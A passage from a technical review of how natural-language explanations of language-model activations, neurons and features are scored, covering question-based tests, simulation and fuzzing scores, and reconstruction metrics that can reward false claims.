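| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.12 |
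| Guessing without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.11 | 0.00 |

In this test, the AVPO inverter was itself a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both before and after preference training, it usually left the name out. This is its advantage over the three earlier methods, because a wrong name is much more dangerous than a missing one to someone reading a patient's record.

The definition of an invented name was broad enough to include initials and placeholders such as "NAME_1", which an oracle gave in two of the published examples. Few readers would mistake these for real names. In another example, the source sentence is about a Mrs Wicks. AVPO called her "GD", UAV "Mrs. GD", and the oracle and LatentQA "Mrs. G". Zhao and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that something in the activation favours those letters, although they don't match the source. But the tools were all built from the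 same Llama model, so they could also share a tendency to produce those letters when guessing.

An activation may contain a detail that is missing from its explanation, as the results for sex show. Four rounds of preference training lowered AVPO's accuracy from 96% to 70%, no better than guessing without any text. The earlier methods were right at least 99% of the time on the same summaries, so the activations contained the information. Every method failed on names, so the results don't show whether the activations lack the names or the tools can't read them.

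When the questions are fixed and each asks for a clearly defined kind of information, Zhao and colleagues' data mostly show the ordering that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, with themes easier than details. In the same table, all five tools scored between 0.38 and 0.52 on the main complaint, which is the closest thing to a theme in these sentences, but none scored above 0.12 on the further finding. Sex is the obvious exception, but it has only two possible values here, and guessing alone gets 70%.

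### Why the two studies rank themes and details differently

#### Claims volunteered and questions answered

Every false detail in an NLA's explanation lowers its accuracy, whereas a question tests only one point. Suppose a verbalizer describes the text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002, as "the 54th directors' awards, hosted by Steve Martin in Chicago in May". Of the four details it gives (the number, host, city and month), only the number is right, so its detail accuracy is 25%. But Zhao and colleagues' detail question for this text asks for the number of the event in its series, so the same description would earn full marks.

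Conversely, a description that gave only the correct host would have a detail accuracy of 100% but a detail score of zero. Both results are valid because the measures have different uses. A reader deciding whether to believe a statement needs detail accuracy, the share of volunteered claims that are true. The detail score, the share of questions the tool can answer, is for a reader who wants to know something specific.

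#### What counts as a gist and what counts as a detail

The gist questions in the AVPO test were harder than their name suggests because they required specific details. The model answer for the awards text gives the year being honoured, the date, the hotel and the host. The judge did not see this answer, but it was instructed to look for the text's specific facts and to give zero to generic statements and to answers with the right category but the wrong specifics. "An award ceremony was held" would count as a supported theme claim in the NLA analysis but would probably score zero here.

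Some detail questions were easy by comparison. In one text, a user asks for a diagnostic quiz about students' use of social media, made of Likert-scale questions (which ask how strongly someone agrees). The detail question is "What type of questions should the quiz include?" Anyone who reads it learns that the text is about a quiz and can guess from a short list of formats. The gist question, "What is the text mainly focused on?", contains no clue. Oracles and LatentQA receive the question along with the activation, so they can use such clues directly.

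The distinction between gist and detail questions is also loose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some detail questions are about theme, tone or the purpose of a request, and that they did not check separately whether the gist and detail questions for each text were distinct. Averaging over six kinds of text blurs the distinction further, because a tweet contains fewer names and dates than a Wikipedia paragraph. Wikipedia was among the hardest sources for all the methods.

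Training also helped the question-answering tools. Zhao and colleagues retrained the oracle, LatentQA and UAV on about 330,000 questions and answers of the same two kinds, so these tools, unlike an NLA, had practice at guessing the usual answers to such questions.

#### The length of the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on activations from contexts of more than 500 tokens, while the AVPO texts had at most 64. An activation has the same size however much text precedes it, so the details in explanations will probably be less accurate for longer texts.

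In *Rep2Text*, an earlier study from the AVPO group, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained separate decoders to recover Wikipedia passages of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from the activation at the last token. Single-word overlap, measured by ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to about 0.36 for 64, while a judge's ratings for topic and for key entities fell more slowly. In a further test with a smaller model, word overlap fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256, but the topic score stayed at 0.68 or above. Greater length therefore reduces accuracy most for exact wording, which would hurt an NLA's quotations in particular.

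Even in short texts, entities are harder to recover than topics. For 16-token passages, the topic ratings in *Rep2Text* ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across several combinations of models, and the entity ratings from 0.64 to 0.75. The two rating scales may not be equivalent, but the gap appeared in every combination. On clinical summaries like those in the AVPO study, the topic scores were 0.56 and 0.64 for two models, and the entity scores were 0.47 and 0.48. One decoded passage correctly began as a list of films submitted for the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, but it gave the 80th ceremony instead of the 37th and 14 films instead of 18.

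So length can explain part of the NLA's trouble with details, but not why details matched or beat the gist in the AVPO test. Most of that difference probably comes from the questions. Applying both methods to the same explanations of the same texts would test this directly. One method would grade every claim in the explanations, and the other would use questions about a fixed list of themes, names and numbers.

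### When gist and detail move apart

A higher score for meaning can come with a lower score for names and numbers, even with the same tool and the same texts. Zhao and colleagues compared several rewards for training AVPO, this time using Qwen3-4B both to supply the activations and to decode them. Each version had one round of preference training. Anchor F1 measures the overlap of names and numbers between the source text and the reconstruction.

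| Reward | Gist | Detail | Anchor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Anchor F1 only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| 35% gist, 35% detail, 30% anchor F1 | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding only the gist lowered anchor F1 but raised the detail score more than rewarding detail did. This is consistent with the detail questions being loose, since a tool that captures the text's meaning better can answer many of them without recovering any names. Rewarding only anchor F1 slightly improved accuracy on names and numbers but barely changed the question scores.

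Five repeated runs with the mixed reward improved the gist score by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The fall in anchor F1 was smaller and is less certain, because those runs did not measure its variation. But anchor F1 also declined gradually over later rounds of training with the Qwen3-4B inverter, while gist and detail scores kept rising.

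The fall is more striking because the researchers had tried to prevent it. When both texts in a training pair had a defined anchor F1, they kept the pair only if the preferred text scored at least as high as the rejected one. They applied this rule even when the reward was based on the gist alone. AVPO still learned to produce texts that matched fewer names and numbers overall.

Anchor F1 can fall even if the number of correct names stays the same. If a source has four names and numbers and a reconstruction has two, one of them correct, the score is $2/(4+2) = 0.33$. Adding three wrong names would lower it to $2/(4+5) = 0.22$. The Llama inverter showed a similar pattern on Wikipedia texts after preference training. Excluding outputs that had collapsed into repetition, it recovered almost the same share of the source's names and numbers as before, but a smaller share of those it produced were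 correct.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a similar effect. It scores vagueness and hallucination separately, and the hallucination score at first got worse as the researchers improved the training recipe step by step. They attribute this to training on conversations, which led the oracle to make more specific claims and so created more chances for errors to be detected.

Bazzani and Mossing saw the opposite trade-off when they penalised false claims throughout the training of an NLA for Qwen3-8B. One source text announces a Korean language programme event with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The ordinary NLA's explanation placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event about Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting", which is less specific but names no wrong university.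 It still misquoted the text's last words, "raise awareness of", as "highlight the awareness of".

The researchers instead used a shorter penalty phase at the end of training, which substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. They measured this on 1,000 web documents and chat transcripts, with one explanation for each. A judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the model's activations, so it lost some sensitivity to what was in the activation.

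## Simulation scores for neuron and feature explanations

An explanation of a neuron or a feature describes its behaviour over many texts, so a grader cannot check it against one source text. The usual test is whether a reader of the explanation can predict when the neuron or feature is active. A simulation score measures how well those predictions match the real activity. A false detail lowers the score only if it leads to wrong predictions on the test passages, and it often doesn't when the passages are chosen in the most common way.

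### Predicting activity token by token

OpenAI introduced the method in its 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was highly active and wrote an explanation. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read the explanation and some new passages, and predicted the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. If $a_t$ is the real activity at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ the prediction, and the bars denote averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

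$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

Suppose a neuron responds to royalty, and the test passage is "The queen greeted the old king". The table gives the real activity and the predictions from two explanations.

| | The | queen | greeted | the | old | king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
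| Predicted from "royalty" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from "kings" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The real activity and the predictions from "royalty" both average 3. Subtracting the averages and applying the formula gives $90/\sqrt{78 \times 110} = 0.97$. The same calculation for "kings" gives $30/\sqrt{78 \times 30} = 0.62$. Halving all the predictions would change neither score, because correlation doesn't depend on their scale. "Kings" scores lower only because this passage happens to mention a queen.

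Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random passages may contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also used "top-and-random" samples, which combined five passages with very strong activity and five random ones for each neuron. Another reason, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) mention in *Automated Interpretability*, is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and there may be no short explanation that covers them all.

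Most scores were still low. Out of 307,200 neurons, OpenAI found over 1,000 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons with a weaker simulator, and GPT-4's explanations averaged only 0.12.

OpenAI also defined an ablation score, which tests whether the predicted activity would have the right effect inside GPT-2. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measured how far GPT-2's next-token probabilities moved. They compared this shift, $D_{\text{sim}}$, with the shift $D_{\text{mean}}$ that resulted from holding the neuron at its average:

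$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than always guessing the average score 0. Because this test takes a lot of compute, OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Detection, fuzzing and generated texts

Sparse autoencoders produce millions of features, and token-by-token simulation is too expensive for that many. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that its new pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The pipeline costs less because it replaces predictions at every token with yes-or-no questions.

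In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several whole passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the explanation describes those tokens. For a feature that responds to positions in American football, "tight end" might be marked in a correct example and "about" in an incorrect one.

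Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a feature whose explanation was about verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scoring model recognised the right tokens once they were marked, but the explanation was too vague about context to predict which passages would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. Across 81 explanations, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

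A third approach writes new texts from the explanation and runs them through the model. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, call their version Summarize and Score (SASC). It works on any function $f$ that assigns a number to a text, such as a neuron's average activity. A language model proposes five explanations from the short phrases that produce the strongest responses. For each explanation it then writes ten sentences that match and ten unrelated ones. The score is the difference between the average responses, in units of $\sigma_f$, the standard deviation of $f$ over ordinary text:

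$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{matching text})] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{unrelated text})]}{\sigma_f}.$$

SASC keeps the explanation with the highest score. Singh and colleagues tested it on 54 artificial functions they had built to respond to known descriptions, and it recovered 88% of the descriptions. In one failure, SASC explained a function for ungrammatical text as "language", which is far too broad. The method also describes only the inputs that produce the strongest responses.

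EleutherAI tried a similar test on features of GPT-2, asking a model to use each explanation to write ten sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the sentences activated the feature. The explanations may have left out essential context, but the model may also have written poor examples.

### Broad explanations and invented restrictions

An explanation that is too broad predicts activity where the feature has none. These false positives lower precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. An explanation that adds a restriction the feature does not have misses real activity. These false negatives lower recall, the share of real activations that the explanation predicts.

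In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 passages, 100 mention royalty, and five of those mention King Jungjong of Joseon. One neuron responds only to Jungjong but is given the explanation "royalty", while another responds to all royalty but is given the explanation "King Jungjong of Joseon".

| Neuron responds to | Explanation | Correct predictions | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
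|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungjong | "royalty" | 5 | 95 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| Royalty | "King Jungjong of Joseon" | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100% | 5% |

For simplicity, each passage gets a 1 if the neuron is active and a 0 otherwise, and predictions are coded the same way. Over all 10,000 passages, the correlation between the two is 0.22 for both explanations, so it detects both errors but doesn't distinguish between them.

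A sample of top-activating and random passages can hide an explanation's errors. For the Jungjong neuron, the five top passages all mention Jungjong, so "royalty" correctly predicts activity in each of them. The error appears only if one of the five random passages mentions another royal person, which happens in about 5% of samples. In the other 95%, "royalty" gets a correlation of 1.

If the royalty neuron happens to respond most strongly to passages about Jungjong, all five top passages may mention him, and the invented restriction then also gets a perfect score about 95% of the time. If only one of the five mentions him, the correlation falls to 0.33. So the sample doesn't reveal that a restriction is invented when the strongest examples all fit it.

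This can easily happen, because the explainer often sees only the strongest examples. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer working from top examples described a feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. With examples from the whole range of activity, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, and detection accuracy was 0.54 instead of 0.89.

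In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 scoring measures penalize explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They took correct labels for a concept and either deleted half of them at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added enough to double their number, which made it too broad. A good measure should score the altered labels lower. Correlation over uniformly sampled inputs did so in more than 99% of cases for both changes. With top-and-random sampling, correlation gave lower scores to 88% of the narrow concepts but only 60% of the broad ones.

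Balanced accuracy, a common measure for detection and fuzzing, averages the accuracy on active and inactive passages. It caught only 54% of the broad concepts. In the Jungjong example, "royalty" is right about all five active passages and about 9,900 of the 9,995 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 99.5% even though 95 of its 100 positive predictions are wrong. The explanation "King Jungjong of Joseon" scores 52.5% for the royalty neuron, barely above chance.

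Scoring on texts generated from the explanation has the opposite bias. Texts about Jungjong would all activate the royalty neuron, so the explanation that wrongly restricts it to Jungjong would score very well. Texts about royalty in general would rarely mention Jungjong, so the broad explanation of the neuron that responds only to him would fail.

Another remedy is to choose inactive passages that resemble the active ones, such as passages about other Korean kings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) does this, using up to 50 active passages per feature, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive ones in which a similar feature is active. It reports the scores for random and similar passages separately.

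### Precision and recall of high-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured these errors among the explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

Their observational test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the words and phrases the explanation describes and no others. To look for false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, and they put these into sentences. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand.

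GPT-4's explanations of neurons had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50, and an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56. Randomly paired neurons and explanations scored zero on F1, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information, but a reader who relied on them would often be wrong. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

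Within this group, higher simulation scores were not associated with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Since all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, this doesn't rule out a relationship over the full range. The test was also strict, because it counted any activity above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2's behaviour in the way their explanations implied. For example, to test a neuron that supposedly represents years, the researchers give GPT-2 the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's value with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that GPT-2 uses, GPT-2's answer should change to 2001.

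The researchers ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing the values of many neurons at once. Neurons with relevant, high-scoring explanations changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons, except for numbers. Neurons whose measured activity tracked the relevant words had much more effect. So the concepts did affect GPT-2 through its neurons, but the explanations were poor guides to which neurons mattered. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's value changed GPT-2's behaviour, so an explanation could be right about a neuron's inputs and still fail this test.

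They also found that many explanations were too ambiguous to test exactly. One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could include or exclude question marks. The theme is sentence-ending punctuation, but a reader cannot tell whether the added detail, periods, is a restriction or just an example. Over 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", which makes their scope similarly unclear.

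### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Simulation was still the most widespread automated test in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a 2025 survey by Feldhus and Kopf that lists eleven studies using it. They object that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the explanation. They see a shift towards tests like those of Huang and colleagues, which check what activates a feature and what effect it has.

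A high score also doesn't show that a feature matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. A feature can follow a pattern that is easy to describe, such as a particular word in the input, even if the model hasn't learned anything.

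Scores for individual features are often unstable as well. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. This share, the intraclass correlation, is close to 1 when each feature's score is stable. For simulation, it was about zero when the researchers drew a new random set of activating examples. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, so they are safer to use than the score of any one feature.

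Fuzzing scores were inconsistent even when the researchers only reworded the explanations. Their intraclass correlation was 0.24 for one model and 0.27 for the other, compared with 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that fuzzing agreed best with human raters. Both results can be true, since a score may follow human ratings within one fixed procedure and still change when the wording does. This sensitivity to wording is a reason not to rely on fuzzing alone.

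Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that how the test is built can also give away the answers. In most of the passages stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, the middle token has the strongest activation. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation. On 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

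Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and when those in the inactive passages were placed randomly, the middle-token rule's score fell to 0.880. However, a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of position, scored 0.969. The language models rarely repeated the middle-token rule's few mistakes, so they probably weren't using this shortcut. Even so, an accuracy of 0.838 is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

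Chen also divides OpenAI's correlation into a part for choosing the right passages and a part for choosing the right tokens within them:

$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta} + r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat{\eta}^2}.$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted average activity, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations from those averages. $\eta^2$ and $\hat{\eta}^2$ are the shares of variation in the real and predicted activity that lie between passages. An explanation that gives only the right subject can score well on the between-passage part while giving little information about which tokens matter.

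In a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's dataset, a simulator that knew each passage's average activation exactly, but nothing about individual tokens, would have scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. On new passages cut at random points, so that the middle token no longer gave a clue, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among features. Explanations can therefore help a simulator a good deal, and comparing its scores with right and shuffled explanations shows how much.

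### Explanations of a single activation

A simulation score needs one value that varies over many tokens. An NLA explanation describes a list of values at one token of one text, so there is no set of activating texts to predict and no correlation to calculate.

Huang and colleagues define the meaning of an explanation as the set of strings it covers. A grader can likewise treat a claim about a source text as true if the text belongs to the set that the claim describes. Claim-level accuracy then penalises invented restrictions but not excessive breadth. For example, if the text is about Jungjong, the claim that it is about royalty is true, and the grader checks no other texts on which it could be a false positive. But the claim that a text is about Jungjong is false if the text is about another king. The counterparts of precision and recall here are the accuracy and coverage of claims.

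A grader can still test an explanation against other texts by using it as a search query. Paulo and colleagues do this for features with embedding scoring. A small model converts the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers, which are compared to check whether the passages that activate the feature are closest to the explanation. For a single activation, the grader would use the explanation to pick the source text from a set of candidates.

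The other texts in the line-up would determine what the test measures. A reader might need only "a man's real name" to find the passage about Jonn Hart among random web pages, but would need the correct name to find it among passages about other performers with stage names. There, "Kristopher Ellis" would be no help or would point to the wrong passage. Reporting success on the two line-ups separately would distinguish correct themes from correct details, as random and similar inactive passages do for features. Choosing a scorer would take some care, since embedding scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings of feature explanations. Shuffling the explanations among activations would show how often a scorer picks the right text without help from the explanation.

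Explanations can also help predict other things. A reader who has not seen the text can use the explanation to answer questions about the text, an auditor can use it to predict how the model will behave after a change to the prompt, and a reconstructor can use it to predict the activation itself.

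## Reconstruction scores and why they miss false details

An NLA has a built-in test of its explanations: its reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. If the result is close to the original, the explanation must contain information about the activation, but its sentences may still be false. In one experiment, an NLA whose claims were almost all false rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one.

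### The argument for reconstruction as a test

The reconstructor sees only the explanation, so it can reach a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) only if differences between the explanations reflect differences between the activations.

There is some evidence that explanations improve as the score rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations for which they knew part of what the activation should contain. As training raised the FVE of the NLAs for three Claude models, results on these evaluations improved, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. FVE was a poorer guide for comparing different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five evaluations.

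### How a false sentence can keep a good score

To conclude from a reconstruction score that an explanation is true, one would also have to assume that the reconstructor uses every sentence and gives each word its ordinary meaning, but training does not guarantee either.

If the reconstructor ignores a sentence $s$, adding it to an explanation $z$ changes nothing:

$$AR(z + s) = AR(z).$$

An explanation can include a false claim without getting a lower reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its explanation lists these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough to reconstruct the state. If someone replaced the added claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

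A false word can also be useful to the reconstructor. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Rome" whenever it would have written "Paris", and the reverse. Call this swap $\pi$. A reconstructor $AR'$ that learns to undo the swap makes exactly the same errors as before:

$$\lVert h - AR'(\pi(z)) \rVert^2 = \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2.$$

The FVE stays the same even though the claims about the two cities are now wrong. The initial training on summaries and the penalty for drifting from their style discourage such a swap, but the reconstruction error does not.

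Denamganaï found that a single false claim has little effect on reconstruction in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In one explanation, for example, another model changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, edits that falsified one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using the explanation of a different conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

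The geometry explains why the effect of a small edit is so weak. The reconstructor normally misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Replacing one token moves its estimate by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these small angles as lengths, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees},$$

an increase of 0.06.

The explanations still identified their activations very well. The right explanation scored higher than those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Among 40 activations, the original explanations identified the correct one 95.0% of the time, and versions with false claims did so 94.9% of the time. But the same reconstructor scored an original explanation above a version with one false claim barely more often than chance.

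### An NLA trained on false summaries

Zhang and Turner tested whether reconstruction would correct an NLA that had learned from false descriptions. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and varied only the instructions to Claude, which wrote the initial summaries. For the normal NLA, Claude described the two or three features most useful for predicting the next words. For the other NLA, Claude had to identify those features and write related statements that were completely false.

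One of Claude's summaries was supposed to be false but was partly correct. The source text, about a thesaurus of Beethoven terms, breaks off at "eight hierarch". Claude correctly identified the genre as library cataloguing and quoted the broken-off phrase, but wrongly predicted a closing parenthesis and a Roman numeral.

Zhang and Turner ran both finished NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the explanations into claims and judged whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the source text.

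| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after training on summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE between the two NLAs but left a more than tenfold gap in plausibility. Someone comparing only the final FVE scores, 0.70 and 0.68, would have no reason to suspect that one of the NLAs had learned from false statements. In the normal run, plausibility fell by almost two-thirds while FVE rose. The Claude NLAs did not show this decline, and their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

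The comparison between the two runs is more informative than the percentages. The judge was supposed to extract only one or two claims per sentence, so it may have combined a correct theme with several invented details and marked the whole claim down. The false-summary NLA described the exercise text from the earlier grading example as a book about exercise for rehabilitation. The text is not a book, but the explanation still mentions exercise and correctly gives "exer" as the last fragment. Zhang and Turner also tested only one fairly small and dated model, with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used.

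### What training does remove

Reconstruction does filter out some kinds of false text. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries. The verbalizer trained on them reliably ended its explanations with this sentence, but reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run.

In a harder version, Claude added a love of Carthage to its descriptions, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. At the end, 1,000 explanations contained two mentions, one of them about a graduation from Carthage College, and neither was admiring.

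Explanations in these runs could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that appears in every explanation uses some of them without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Replacing it with words that vary with the activation improves the score. The metaphors varied somewhat, but plainer wording could convey the same information in fewer words.

These experiments suggest that if the model that writes the summaries inserts the same opinion everywhere, training will probably remove it. But training may not remove an invented king who appears mainly in explanations of texts about Korean history, because his name helps the reconstructor.

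### Where the reconstructor gets its information

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why mostly false explanations can score so well. One is that a few true fragments may be enough for a high score. Explanations from the open-model NLAs usually have three paragraphs. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and interprets the nearby text, and the third describes the last token. In an earlier test with the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B, removing the third paragraph greatly increased the reconstruction error, while removing both of the others had little effect.

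Zhang and Turner then trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, close to the normal NLA's 0.70 after 780. Claude's false summaries usually got the last words right, so they preserved the most useful part.

Bazzani and Mossing found further evidence that the words near the end matter most. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Its explanations contained runs of copied text averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. An explanation could therefore earn much of its score by quoting the last few words, even if everything else in it were wrong.

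The other suggested reason is that the false claims carry information. Claude's false account of the textile workshop, for example, was still about a textile craft. Claude's choice of falsehoods might also depend on the source text in ways that a reconstructor can learn but a reader wouldn't notice. Zhang and Turner did not test this, but in experiments on "subliminal learning", a model picked up another model's favourite animal by training on number sequences that the other model had written.

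Both explanations are probably partly right. The paragraph tests favour the explanation based on true fragments. But in the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment described earlier, replacing names, numbers and quotations, most of them invented, lowered the FVE considerably, which is hard to explain if the reconstructor was ignoring them.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asked how many individual claims the reconstruction depends on. The audit used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary web text. Its reconstruction score is a cosine, adjusted for chance:

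$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}.$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation and $f$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the scale differs from that of FVE.

A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims. For each, another model changed that claim to a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. If $z$ is the original explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ the version with claim $c$ changed, the effect of the claim is

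$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim is grounded if this drop exceeds a chosen threshold. The original explanations had a score of 0.84, but very few of their specific claims were grounded:

| Threshold | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

One model that Dingeto tried for the edits often rewrote the text around the target claim, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The audit therefore used a different model, which changed only the target claim in 99.3% of cases.

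These percentages are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. When Dingeto used reconstruction to look for topics that the activations were known to encode, it recovered only 28% of them. If the audit also caught 28% of the grounded claims, the true figure at the middle threshold would be about 7.5% rather than 2.1%. This estimate is rough because the two tests differ. The audit could also miss some grounded claims because of repetition, since changing one mention of a name may have little effect if the explanation gives the same clue elsewhere.

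Many small effects can also add up. Masking all the content words in the explanations reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.75. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist. But paraphrases usually preserve both names and themes, and masking content words removes both, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Better evidence comes from probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read information from activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered the gist about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. Much of the detail may therefore be missing from the activation, or present only in a form that a linear probe can't read. An accurate verbalizer would have to leave out any detail that the activation doesn't contain.

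### Grounded claims and true claims

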